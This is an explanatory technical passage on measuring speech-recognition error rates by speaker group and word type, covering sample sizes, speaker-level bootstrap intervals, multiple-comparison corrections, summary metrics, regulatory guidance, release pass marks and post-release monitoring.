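All the general-purpose systems had WERs between 60% and 85% on names. The benchmark also reports one WER for the three kinds of recording together, which for Whisper-large-v3 is 43.23%. That figure doesn't show that the model gets about a fifth of the words in the number recordings wrong and nearly three-quarters of the names. On LibriSpeech, the same model's WER is 2.01%.

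Sahara V2's lead calls for some caution. Ashungafac and colleagues work for Intron Health, which makes the model and released the recordings of names. They report 40% to 70% for open models on names in their text, but 66% to 79% in their table. A model trained on African English would probably do better on these recordings, but an outside test would measure the size of its advantage more reliably.

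African speakers recorded all the names in the benchmark, so it can't show whether recognisers fail on "Okafor" because of the word or because of the speaker's accent. The street-name study has the opposite limitation, with several groups of speakers but only one kind of word. A combined design would separate the two causes by having people from Lagos and people from Ohio each record Nigerian surnames, American surnames and ordinary sentences. If the Nigerian surnames fail equally for both groups, the problem is vocabulary, and if everything fails more often for the Lagos speakers, the problem is accent. The Ohio speakers would need to hear each unfamiliar name before saying it, or the test would count their mispronunciations as the recogniser's errors.

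## Working out how much test data is needed

When a test set is split into groups, each group's error rate is based on fewer words. A set of 10,000 reference words has about 700 rare ones, and if seven speaker groups share those equally, each group has 100. The main practical objection to group rates is that a rate based on so few words can vary widely by chance. A tester can calculate how widely before recording anything.

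### The margin on a single rate

If every word were an independent trial, like a coin toss, the 95% interval for a miss rate p measured on n words would be about

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In Borodin and colleagues' LibriSpeech data, the recogniser OWSM missed 32.9% of 380 very rare words. The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 38%. OWSM missed 1.5% of the 7,930 common words, where the margin is only 0.3 points. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many words.

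The formula fails when a group has no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The highest plausible rate is then about 3.7 divided by the number of words in the group. The true rate could still be as high as 0.05% after no errors on 7,889 common words, or 6% after none on 60 rare words.

### Telling 30% from 32%

Comparing two systems takes more data than measuring one. The usual plan accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call the test's power. As *Comparative Separation* (2026) explains, power depends on the significance threshold, the size of the difference and the number of samples. For two miss rates, p1 and p2, measured on separate recordings, each system needs about

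n = 7.85 × [p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance threshold and power. Telling a 30% rare-word error rate from a 32% one takes about 8,400 rare words per system. If rare words make up 7% of the text, the test needs 120,000 reference words. LibriSpeech's cleaner test set has about 52,600, so at the same 7% it would contain some 3,700 rare words and could reliably detect only differences of about three points or more.

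Scoring both systems on the same audio lowers the requirement, because the words that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Only the words on which they disagree matter:

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of words on which they disagree) / (p1 − p2)²

In the invented comparison of two versions, version 2 fixed 35 of 700 rare words and broke 56, so the versions disagreed on 13% of them. At that rate, distinguishing a rare-word error rate of 30% from one of 32% takes about 2,550 rare words, or 36,000 reference words, which is well within the size of LibriSpeech's cleaner set. The reduction in test data is largest when the versions are closely related, such as a model and its compressed copy. Two systems with unrelated errors would disagree on 43% of the rare words, and each would still need to be tested on 8,400.

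In the invented comparison, the miss rate rose from 25% to 28%. On separate recordings, the margin of error on that 3-point rise would be 4.6 points, so the tester couldn't rule out that nothing had changed. On the same recordings, the margin is 2.7 points, which is just small enough to rule that out.

### Errors that come in clusters

All these figures are too optimistic, because words aren't independent. One slammed door can spoil several neighbouring words, and a misheard word can make the recogniser get the next one wrong. If speakers mention a patient called Mateo 21 times, those mentions are closer to one trial than to 21. Sentences from one speaker also share an accent, a microphone and a room.

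A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the effect. If utterances come in clusters of m, and the errors within a cluster have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the variance of the result grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 30 utterances per speaker and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45, so 3,000 utterances are worth about 1,200 independent ones.

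Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated this for two systems with true WERs of 10.0% and 9.5%, each tested on 3,000 utterances. In each of 1,000 simulated tests, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference in WER, treating the utterances as independent. With clusters of 30 utterances and a correlation of 0.05 within clusters, the interval contained the true difference only 78% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, that fell to 41%, and a correct interval would have been 3.5 times as wide, as the formula predicts.

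### The bootstrap, step by step

A tester doesn't need to know the correlation to get a sound interval. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from the test data, provided it re-draws whole clusters. For a change in rare-word WER between two versions, the steps are:

1. For each speaker, write down the number of rare reference words and the number of rare-word errors each version made.
2. Draw speakers at random until there are as many as in the test. Return each one to the pool after drawing, so some appear twice or more and others not at all.
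3. Add up the words and errors of the drawn speakers, calculate each version's rare-word WER and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the differences and drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

Each draw must use the same speakers for both versions, or the benefit of pairing is lost. For a single rate, step 3 has no subtraction. If each speaker recorded only one utterance, re-drawing utterances is the same as re-drawing speakers. In recordings of conversations, the cluster can be the whole conversation. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) describes re-drawing whole speakers as standard practice, but many studies still re-draw utterances.

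The choice matters on real recordings. Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, compared the two methods on LibriSpeech, whose cleaner test set has 2,620 utterances from 40 speakers:

| Quantity | Measured | Interval, re-drawing utterances | Interval, re-drawing speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER of system A, cleaner set | 3.77% | 3.54 to 4.00 | 3.33 to 4.23 |
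| WER of system A, harder set | 10.10% | 9.66 to 10.53 | 8.40 to 12.20 |
| Change from A to B, cleaner set | −0.52 points | −0.67 to −0.35 | −0.71 to −0.32 |
| Change from A to B, harder set | −1.97 points | −2.24 to −1.69 | −2.63 to −1.44 |

On the harder set, resampling speakers makes the interval for one system's WER more than four times as wide, but the interval for the difference between two systems only about twice as wide. Much of the variation between speakers cancels out in a paired comparison because a speaker who is hard for one system is usually hard for the other. It doesn't cancel out in a comparison between two groups of speakers.

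Some published gaps between groups are therefore less certain than their intervals suggest. Ginjala and colleagues calculated their Fair-Speech intervals by resampling utterances 200 times. For Whisper-medium, the interval was 11.83% to 12.92% for Black speakers and 8.58% to 11.13% for White speakers. If resampling speakers instead doubled the widths, the two intervals would overlap, but the gap of about 15 points for wav2vec 2.0 would still be clear.

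Re-drawing only the speakers also leaves out random variation between training runs. Muller and Roberts (2026), in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, adapted recognisers to dysarthric speech, which is hard to understand because of poor muscle control. They trained each version three times and re-drew the training runs along with the speakers. One adaptation method beat another by 0.83 points on average, but the interval ran from 2.06 points better to 1.86 points worse.

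### How many speakers each group needs

For comparisons between speaker groups, the number of people usually matters more than the number of words. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the speakers needed in each group:

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap in WER the tester wants to detect, σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers, and the two z values come from the significance threshold and the power. For a gap of 10 percentage points, a standard deviation of 15 points, and the usual 5% threshold and 80% power, the formula gives about 35 speakers per group.

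They describe the test as one-sided, meaning it looks for a gap in only one direction. But 35 people per group is the requirement for a two-sided test, with z_α = 1.96. A one-sided test has z_α = 1.645 and needs about 28. The two-sided figure is safer, since a tester seldom knows beforehand which group the recogniser will serve worse. Smaller gaps need far more people, about 140 per group for five points and 880 for two.

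More speech from each person helps only up to a point, because it makes each speaker's rate more precise without making the speakers more alike. For rare words the limit is some way off, since a short recording contains so few of them. Suppose the recogniser gets about 30% of rare words wrong, and the true rates of individual speakers have the same standard deviation of 15 points. Adding the chance variation within each speaker gives:

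| Rare words per speaker | Speech per speaker, if 7% of words are rare | Speakers per group for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 minute | 68 |
| 35 | about 3 minutes | 45 |
| 100 | about 9 minutes | 39 |
| No limit | – | 35 |

One minute of speech from each of 68 people works as well as nine minutes from each of 39, with about a fifth as much speech to transcribe. Simulations by Liu and colleagues also show a benefit from more speakers. With the same number of utterances, the bootstrap over utterances raised a false alarm 42.6% of the time with 100 speakers per group and 14.9% of the time with 500.

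### Testing many groups at once

A breakdown by seven ethnic groups and three frequency bands has 21 cells. If two versions of a recogniser are equally good in all of them, and each cell gets its own test at the 5% level, the tester should expect about one false alarm. The chance of at least one is 66% if the tests are independent.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) used a threshold of 0.0018 instead of 0.05 to compare pairs of languages. That is about 0.05 divided by 28, the number of pairs among eight languages.

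Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. For example, three word groups might have p-values of 0.012 for drug names, 0.020 for surnames and 0.045 for numbers. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0167 for all three, so only the drug names pass. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. *Beyond Word Error Rate* used Holm's correction, and one of its thirteen name gaps remained significant.

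Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more test data. With ten groups and Bonferroni's threshold, each group needs about 70% more words to keep the same power. Very small tests can't reach the corrected threshold at all. With six speakers, an exact paired test is based on the 64 ways of swapping the two systems' results within speakers. Even if one system is better for all six, the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With three tests, no result is significant under Holm's method unless at least one p-value is below 0.0167. Muller and Roberts report an uncorrected p-value of 0.031 for their main comparison. They also disclose that an earlier version of the paper named a different comparison as the main one, which readers need to know to judge that p-value.

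The simplest remedy is to choose two or three important groups before scoring, correct for multiple comparisons only across those groups, and treat differences in the others as results to investigate further.

### Small groups that overlap

Crossing race with gender, age and first language soon produces groups with a handful of speakers. Herron and colleagues suggest merging the smallest into an "other" category, though this hides differences among the people in it. Shrinkage keeps the groups separate, but pulls each group's rate towards the average of all groups, and pulls hardest on the rates with the least data behind them:

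adjusted rate = average + w × (group's own rate − average)

w = (variance of true rates between groups) / (that variance + the group's sampling variance)

Suppose the average rare-word miss rate is 30%, and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. A group with 50 rare words has a measured rate of 44%. The sampling standard deviation of that rate is about 6.5 points, so w, the weight given to the group's own rate, is 0.37 and the adjusted rate is 35%. If the group had 1,000 rare words and the same measured rate, w would be 0.92 and the adjusted rate 43%.

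The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues is a more flexible version of this. It predicts each group's rate from its separate traits, such as race and gender, plus a term for each exact combination of traits, and a penalty pulls these terms towards zero. As the penalty grows from zero, the estimates move from each group's own rate towards a single average for everyone. Cross-validation, which checks predictions on held-back data, sets the penalty between these extremes.

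The method was tested on interviews from the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, using 4,282 matched recordings from 105 speakers. Black men had the highest error rates, followed by Black women, white men and white women, and the method moved the rates for Black men and white women towards the middle. Averaging each speaker's recordings first made the intervals much wider and moved the rates further.

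When every recording was treated as independent, the data seemed to show that race and gender combined had an effect beyond their separate effects. The separate effects remained when the analysis used one figure per speaker, but there was no longer evidence for the extra effect. It may still exist, but 105 people are too few to show it.

The true rates were unknown for the speech data, so Herlihy and colleagues could check the method's accuracy only on hospital records, where a much larger dataset supplied the true rates. The method narrowed the intervals on the hospital records by at most 20%. Shrinkage gives a better estimate for a small group, but it doesn't replace recording more people.

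### Getting more rare words

The most realistic way to get more rare words is to record more ordinary use. The 36,000 reference words in the paired example take about four hours of speech, and the 120,000 in the unpaired example take about 13. The vocabulary, speakers and pooled WER remain representative of ordinary use, but more than nine-tenths of the transcription work goes into common words.

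An enriched test uses recordings chosen because they contain many rare words. *Efficient Trie-based Biasing using K-step Prediction for Rare Word Recognition* (2025) uses a collection in which about 15% of the words are outside a list of 10,000 common ones, compared with 2% in LibriSpeech. Its two-hour test set should therefore contain about as many rare words as 15 hours of LibriSpeech.

Enrichment distorts the pooled WER, but a tester can correct most of the distortion by weighting each group's WER by its share of words in real use. Suppose rare words make up 30% of an enriched test, and the WER is 28% on rare words and 3% on common words. The pooled WER is then 10.5%. If rare words make up only 7% of words in real use, the reweighted estimate is 0.07 × 28% + 0.93 × 3% = 4.75%.

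The weighting can't correct for context. A sentence with many rare words gives a recogniser fewer familiar words as context, so both its rare and its common words may be harder to recognise than usual. A short carrier phrase such as "I'm on Junipero Serra" may make the name easier to recognise than usual, because the name is in the same place in every recording.

Researchers should decide whether to enrich a test set before they see the first results. Borodin and colleagues began with 300 LibriSpeech sentences, found that only 37 had more than 15% rare words, and added the 200 sentences with the highest shares of rare words from those remaining. Because they had already seen unclear trends in the first batch, they call their analysis of those trends exploratory.

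Synthetic speech is the cheapest source, since a synthesiser can read any list of names, and the least realistic. Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, measured what it is worth. They had synthesisers read 507 sentences for which they also had real Turkish recordings. They then asked how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a recogniser's true WER equally well. These are some of the results, averaged over six recognisers:

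| Synthesiser and voice | Agreement with real speech on which sentences are hard (1 = perfect) | Gap from real WER (points) | Worth in real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voice | 0.38 | 5.8 | 9 |
| XTTS, clone of the real speaker | 0.44 | 3.6 | 32 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice | 0.41 | 2.7 | 56 |
| Chatterbox, clone with the real recording's sound and noise | 0.50 | 1.4 | 122 |
| VoxCPM2, clone of the real speaker | 0.62 | 10.2 | 3 |

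The best figure, 122, has an interval from 49 to 239, and it fell to 70 with 19 recognisers. VoxCPM2's clones best predicted which sentences are hard, but recognisers made so few errors on them that the WER was about 10 points too low. Generating more sentences would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Synthetic speech did better at ranking recognisers. On these sentences, the Chatterbox versions put the six recognisers in the same order as the real recordings did, though the six differ widely in size and quality, which makes them easier to rank.

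A team can check a synthesiser before relying on it. *Analysis of Domain Shift across ASR Architectures* (2025) accepted synthetic speech only if recognisers had the same WER on it as on real recordings of the same sentences, with a similar mix of substitutions, insertions and deletions. The researchers discarded the output of one synthesiser that failed the check, then used an accepted one to read text on new subjects. For a rare-word test, the real recordings need to contain enough rare words to repeat the check on those words alone, because a synthesiser can match the pooled WER while mispronouncing them.

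## Choosing what to report and what a system must pass

A tester who has broken the error rate down still has to decide which figure to put first in the report and which results should stop a release. Take an invented hospital that uses dictation system P and is thinking of switching to system Q. Doctors from three regions record 100,000 words, and both systems transcribe them:

| Region | Reference words | Errors, P | WER, P | Errors, Q | WER, Q |
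|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70,000 | 2,800 | 4.0% | 3,640 | 5.2% |
| Coast | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5.0% | 500 | 2.5% |
| Islands | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12.0% | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5.00% | 5,140 | 5.14% |

Drug names and doses account for 400 of P's errors and 300 of Q's.

### Six summary figures for the same test

| Summary figure | P | Q | Better system | Question it answers |
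|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled WER | 5.00% | 5.14% | P | How many errors are there per 100 words of the test? |
| Plain average of group WERs | 7.0% | 5.9% | Q | How high is the error rate if every region counts equally? |
| Worst-group WER | 12.0% | 10.0% | Q | How high is it in the region with the most trouble? |
| Gap between worst and best group | 8.0 points | 7.5 points | Q | How many more errors per 100 words does the worst-off region get? |
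| Ratio of worst to best group | 3.0 | 4.0 | P | How many times as many errors does it get? |
| Errors per 100 words, with drug names and doses counting ten times | 8.60 | 7.84 | Q | How much trouble do the errors cause? |

Pooled WER is the right figure when every word matters equally and the test matches real use. If the test matches the hospital's dictation and typists correct every transcript, P would need about 140 fewer corrections than Q per 100,000 words. But suppose the North supplies only half of the hospital's dictation, the Coast 30% and the Islands 20%. Weighting the group rates by those shares gives 5.90% for P and 5.35% for Q, so Q would need fewer corrections. Aksënova and colleagues recommend this weighting. In their example, non-native speakers supply 2% of a test but 15% of real use, so their error rate should get 15% of the weight.

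Even a correctly weighted average can hide large differences between groups. Aksënova and colleagues imagine three groups that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population. One system has WERs of 6.5%, 13.9% and 19.3% for them, and another has 8.9%, 11.4% and 12.4%. Both average 10%. The first system is better for the largest group, but the gap between its best- and worst-served groups is 12.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the second.

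The plain average gives every group the same weight, so it depends on how the tester draws the groups. Splitting the Islands into east and west would raise their total weight from a third to a half without changing any transcript.

Reporting worst-group WER, as Kolluri and colleagues recommend for pruned models, keeps attention on the group with the highest error rate. The figure tends to be too high when groups are small, because the highest of several uncertain rates is often high partly by chance. If a system's true error rate on rare words were 10% in each of seven groups, and the test had 100 rare words per group, the highest measured rate would average about 14%.

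The gap and the ratio measure inequality, and earlier examples showed that either can get worse when transcripts improve. Q has the worse ratio only because its error rate on the Coast is so low.

Weighting errors by their consequences comes closest to measuring what users care about, but someone has to choose the weights. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), the report of a working group that advised the US communications regulator, gives the example "I am not allergic to penicillin". Dropping "am" or "not" adds the same amount to the WER, but only dropping "not" reverses the meaning. The working group discussed a scheme called VIME, which sorts errors by how they affect the reader but doesn't say how much each type should count. Automatic measures compare meanings without human judgement. In an example from Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), "snack" for "snake"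 and "go to meet" for "go meet" have the same WER, but a measure of distance in meaning gives 0.40 for the first and 0.07 for the second.

The stakes in medicine are high. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of bias in speech systems, cite studies that found more dictation errors for accented speech, and wrong drug names and doses among dictation errors. The hospital doesn't need an exact weight to compare P and Q, though. It can work out the weight at which they tie:

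4,600 + 400w = 4,840 + 300w, so w = 2.4

Q does less harm if a wrong drug name or dose is more than 2.4 times as harmful as another error. Most doctors would probably put that ratio far higher.

When a test has no information about speakers' backgrounds, the tester can instead report percentiles of WER across speakers, as Aksënova and colleagues suggest. With 200 speakers, ten have a WER above the 95th percentile.

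For most purposes, a report should lead with the pooled WER, weighted to match real use, alongside the worst-group WER and the error rate on the words where mistakes do the most harm. The gap and the ratio belong further down, with the group rates they come from.

### What researchers and leaderboards publish

Cheng, Clemmensen and Das counted the measures used in 305 papers on speech recognition results from the 2023 to 2025 meetings of Interspeech, a major speech conference. Their paper shares the title *Beyond Word Error Rate* with the dictation study described earlier. They found that 86.6% of the papers used WER. 180 papers used only WER, and 84 used more than one measure. The next most common measure was character error rate, at 35%, and about 1% of papers used a measure of distance in meaning. The survey was informal, and it didn't record how many papers split their WER by speaker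 or word group.

Public leaderboards also rank systems by one number. The Open ASR Leaderboard's English ranking averages the WER over eight test sets. One set has 100 hours of financial meetings, and another has three hours of TED talks. If each set counts equally, the talks get an eighth of the weight. In a pooled WER, they would get about 2% and the meetings nearly 60%. Equal weights keep one large set from deciding the ranking, but neither weighting matches any particular product's users. In the March 2026 results that Srivastav and colleagues published, the top ten systems had WERs between 5.42% and 6.05%, so a different weighting could easily change their order.

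The leaderboard has since added a partial breakdown. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes about 30 hours of private recordings from two data companies, with separate averages for scripted speech, conversation, American accents and other accents. The private recordings don't count towards the default ranking, but users can include them to see how each system's position changes.

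The average for other accents combines six test sets from Australia, Canada, India and Britain, so it could hide a poor result on Indian English. Hugging Face withholds the score for each set because developers might tune their systems to a particular accent or data company. A company testing its own product can look at every group without this problem if it keeps its recordings private. The averages also don't separate rare words from common ones.

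Some developers already publish more detail. *Sada-ASR* (2026) describes an Arabic recogniser and reports its average WER over six public test sets, 17.17%. It also lists the WER of 12 systems on each variety of Arabic in a private test, with a 95% interval for the difference between Sada-ASR and one rival. Readers can use the table to check whether the system is better for speakers of a particular dialect.

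### What official documents ask for

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates services that caption phone calls for people with hearing loss. In 2020 it proposed adding accuracy and delay to the minimum standards for these services, in a notice published in the Federal Register the next year as *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021). By January 2026 the FCC was still developing those standards. In *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), it asked the public what accuracy to require of a related service whose users type their side of a call and read the other. It suggested the standard might need to be stricter for them, since most can't fall back on hearing. When it asked about measures, it didn't mention accents or vocabulary.

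The working group that MITRE convened recommended using WER until something better is available. It wanted test calls to match real ones in accents, background noise and topics, so that if 75% of real calls are residential, 75% of the test calls should be too. The exception was emergency calls, which it wanted to make up a larger share of the test than of real calls because they matter more. These rules make a pooled WER more realistic, but none of the group's six recommendations is to report results separately by accent or vocabulary.

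The US Justice Department declined to set an accuracy figure for captions in its web accessibility rule, according to *Accessibility Testing*, a guide by the consultancy ADA Compliance Pros. In Britain, a draft code from the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, would have streaming services report on the accuracy of their subtitles, according to Ofcom's *Plain English Summary*.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* comes closest to requiring separate results for different groups of speakers. It covers software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The guidance warns that accuracy may vary with accent, dialect, first language and speech disorders, and that products may handle complex clinical terms poorly. It advises hospitals to confirm that a product works well for people with different accents, but doesn't set a maximum error rate or say how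 to confirm this.

Neither the FCC's proposals nor the NHS guidance requires a separate error rate for any group of speakers or words. Other countries may have stricter rules. Buyers can still ask for group rates, because the NHS guidance tells them to define accuracy measures and to clarify what evidence a supplier has on errors. A hospital could include the table from the next section in its contract.

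### A results table

Each row of the table needs the number of speakers and reference words, the group's share of all words, the errors and WER for both systems, and an interval for the change. Here is the hospital's test in that form, with invented intervals:

| Group | Speakers | Reference words (share) | P: errors (WER) | Q: errors (WER) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
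| All words | 200 | 100,000 (100%) | 5,000 (5.00%) | 5,140 (5.14%) | +0.14 (−0.06 to +0.34) |
| North | 140 | 70,000 (70%) | 2,800 (4.0%) | 3,640 (5.2%) | +1.2 (+1.0 to +1.4) |
| Coast | 40 | 20,000 (20%) | 1,000 (5.0%) | 500 (2.5%) | −2.5 (−2.9 to −2.1) |
| Islands | 20 | 10,000 (10%) | 1,200 (12.0%) | 1,000 (10.0%) | −2.0 (−2.9 to −1.1) |
| Rare words | 200 | 7,000 (7%) | 1,750 (25.0%) | 1,680 (24.0%) | −1.0 (−2.2 to +0.2) |
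| Drug names and doses | 200 | 2,000 (2%) | 400 (20.0%) | 300 (15.0%) | −5.0 (−7.4 to −2.6) |
| Rare words, Islands | 20 | 700 (0.7%) | 210 (30.0%) | 224 (32.0%) | +2.0 (−2.2 to +6.2) |

The three regions add up to the total, while the last three rows overlap with them. A note under the table should give the details that another tester would need to reproduce it:

- **Word groups:** the frequency list and cut-off (for example, a Zipf score below 3), and the list of drug names with its date.
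- **Normalisation:** the treatment of capitals, punctuation, numbers, filler words and spelling variants.
- **Scoring:** the program and version, and the rule that assigns insertions to groups.
- **Intervals:** the method, such as 1,000 re-drawings of whole speakers.
- **Set-up:** the version of each system, and any list of expected words it received.
- **Other groups:** every group the tester examined, including those left out of the table.

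Normalisation can hide errors that users see. For example, the Open ASR Leaderboard removes filler words before scoring, so a system isn't penalised for typing every "um", even though someone would have to delete them from a dictated letter.

### Setting pass marks

Many teams set a single limit, such as a rise of no more than 0.4 points in the pooled WER. That limit gives small groups little protection. If a group's share of the words is p and every other group stays the same, the group can lose

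largest hidden loss = pooled limit / p

before the pooled WER breaks the limit. With a limit of 0.4 points, the Islands' WER could rise by 4 points and the rare-word WER by 5.7. The WER on drug names and doses could rise by 20 points, from 20% to 40%.

The remedy is to limit the loss in each important group as well. The hospital might allow a loss of 0.4 points on all words, 0.8 in any region, 2 on rare words, 1 on drug names and doses, and 3 on rare words within a region. The pooled WER is a weighted average of the regional WERs, so if every region met a limit of 0.4 points, the pooled WER would too. The pooled limit therefore matters only when it is stricter than the regional one.

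Converting percentage points into errors per note makes the limits easier to choose, because few doctors could say what WER they need, but they can say whether they would accept a given number of extra errors. In a 250-word note, a 0.8-point rise in WER adds two errors. About 17 of the 250 words are rare, so a 2-point rise in the error rate on rare words adds one error in every three notes. A one-point rise on drug names and doses adds one error in every 20 notes.

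The tester should compare each limit with the whole interval, not just the measured change:

- If the interval lies entirely below the limit, the group passes.
- If the interval lies entirely above the limit, the group fails.
- If the interval includes the limit, the test can't tell.

By these rules, Q passes on all words, the Coast, the Islands, rare words, and drug names and doses. It fails in the North, where even the low end of the interval, a one-point loss, exceeds the limit of 0.8. The result for rare words in the Islands is undecided. The hospital should not switch everyone to Q, even though Q did better on four of the six summary figures. Limits on losses protect people who already depend on a system, so a hospital buying its first system might reasonably choose Q.

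Based on the table, the hospital could also do better than with either system alone by keeping P for doctors in the North and giving Q to the others. The same test would then have 4,300 errors, a pooled WER of 4.3%.

Limits on the change between releases don't stop a slow decline. Five releases in a row could each raise the Islands' WER by 0.7 points, within the limit, and together add 3.5 points. Each new version should therefore also be compared with a fixed earlier version or held to a ceiling on each group's WER. A first release needs ceilings because it has no earlier version to compare with.

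### When a group is too small to judge

The 700 rare words from the Islands can't show whether Q is safe there. If the hospital counted undecided results as passes, the smallest groups would pass almost every time, because their intervals are the widest. If it counted them as failures, a long list of small groups could block any release. Before it sees the results, the team should choose a short list of groups that must pass.

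For a group on that list, the best option is to record more speakers, and the formulas in the previous section give the number needed. If there is no time for that, the team can read every error the new version introduced for the group and release the version to a few users first. The team should report the group as undecided, with its counts, and not as having "no significant loss".

Kolluri and colleagues drew conclusions about a group only if it had at least 200 utterances and 30 minutes of audio, and listed smaller groups in their tables only to show coverage. Publishing a minimum is better than silently dropping small groups. But their minimum is based on recordings, and a minimum number of speakers would be safer.

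### Checking a system after release

Once a system is in use, nobody has a reference transcript for what people say to it. Complaints and corrections are a poor substitute, because users report only the errors they notice. VIME has a category for invisible errors, which change the meaning of a sentence but leave it grammatical and consistent with the conversation. For example, a caption might drop the "not" from "I am not allergic to penicillin."

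To estimate the error rate, the team needs a random sample of audio and people to transcribe it:

1. Draw recordings at random from everything users said in a period, with enough speakers from each important group.
2. Have people transcribe the audio without seeing the recogniser's output.
3. Score the output with the same rules as in the release test.
4. Weight each group's rate by its share of real use to get a pooled WER.
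5. Compare the group rates with the release test and the pass marks.

The sample must not depend on what the recogniser wrote. Searching the transcripts for "Okafor" would miss the recordings where the system wrote "oak", and so understate the error rate. Sampling the recordings with the lowest confidence scores would overstate it. The hospital can find more recordings with rare names by using its appointment lists, which show when a patient called Okafor had a consultation.

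NHS England advises hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Privacy rules may limit how much audio hospitals can keep, and NHS England tells them to check whether they need patients' consent. If they can't use real recordings, volunteers can act out typical consultations, though they may not speak or choose words as real patients do.

The team should also rerun the original test recordings at regular intervals. If the error rate on them changes, the supplier has probably updated the recogniser. If it stays the same while the rate on new recordings rises, the speakers, microphones or vocabulary have probably changed. New words are a common cause, and Aksënova and colleagues give the example of "COVID-19". A frequency list from before 2020 would still put it in the rare group, so the team needs to update the list periodically. After each update,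 it should rescore the old recordings with the new list, because a change in which words count as rare could otherwise look like a change in the recogniser.
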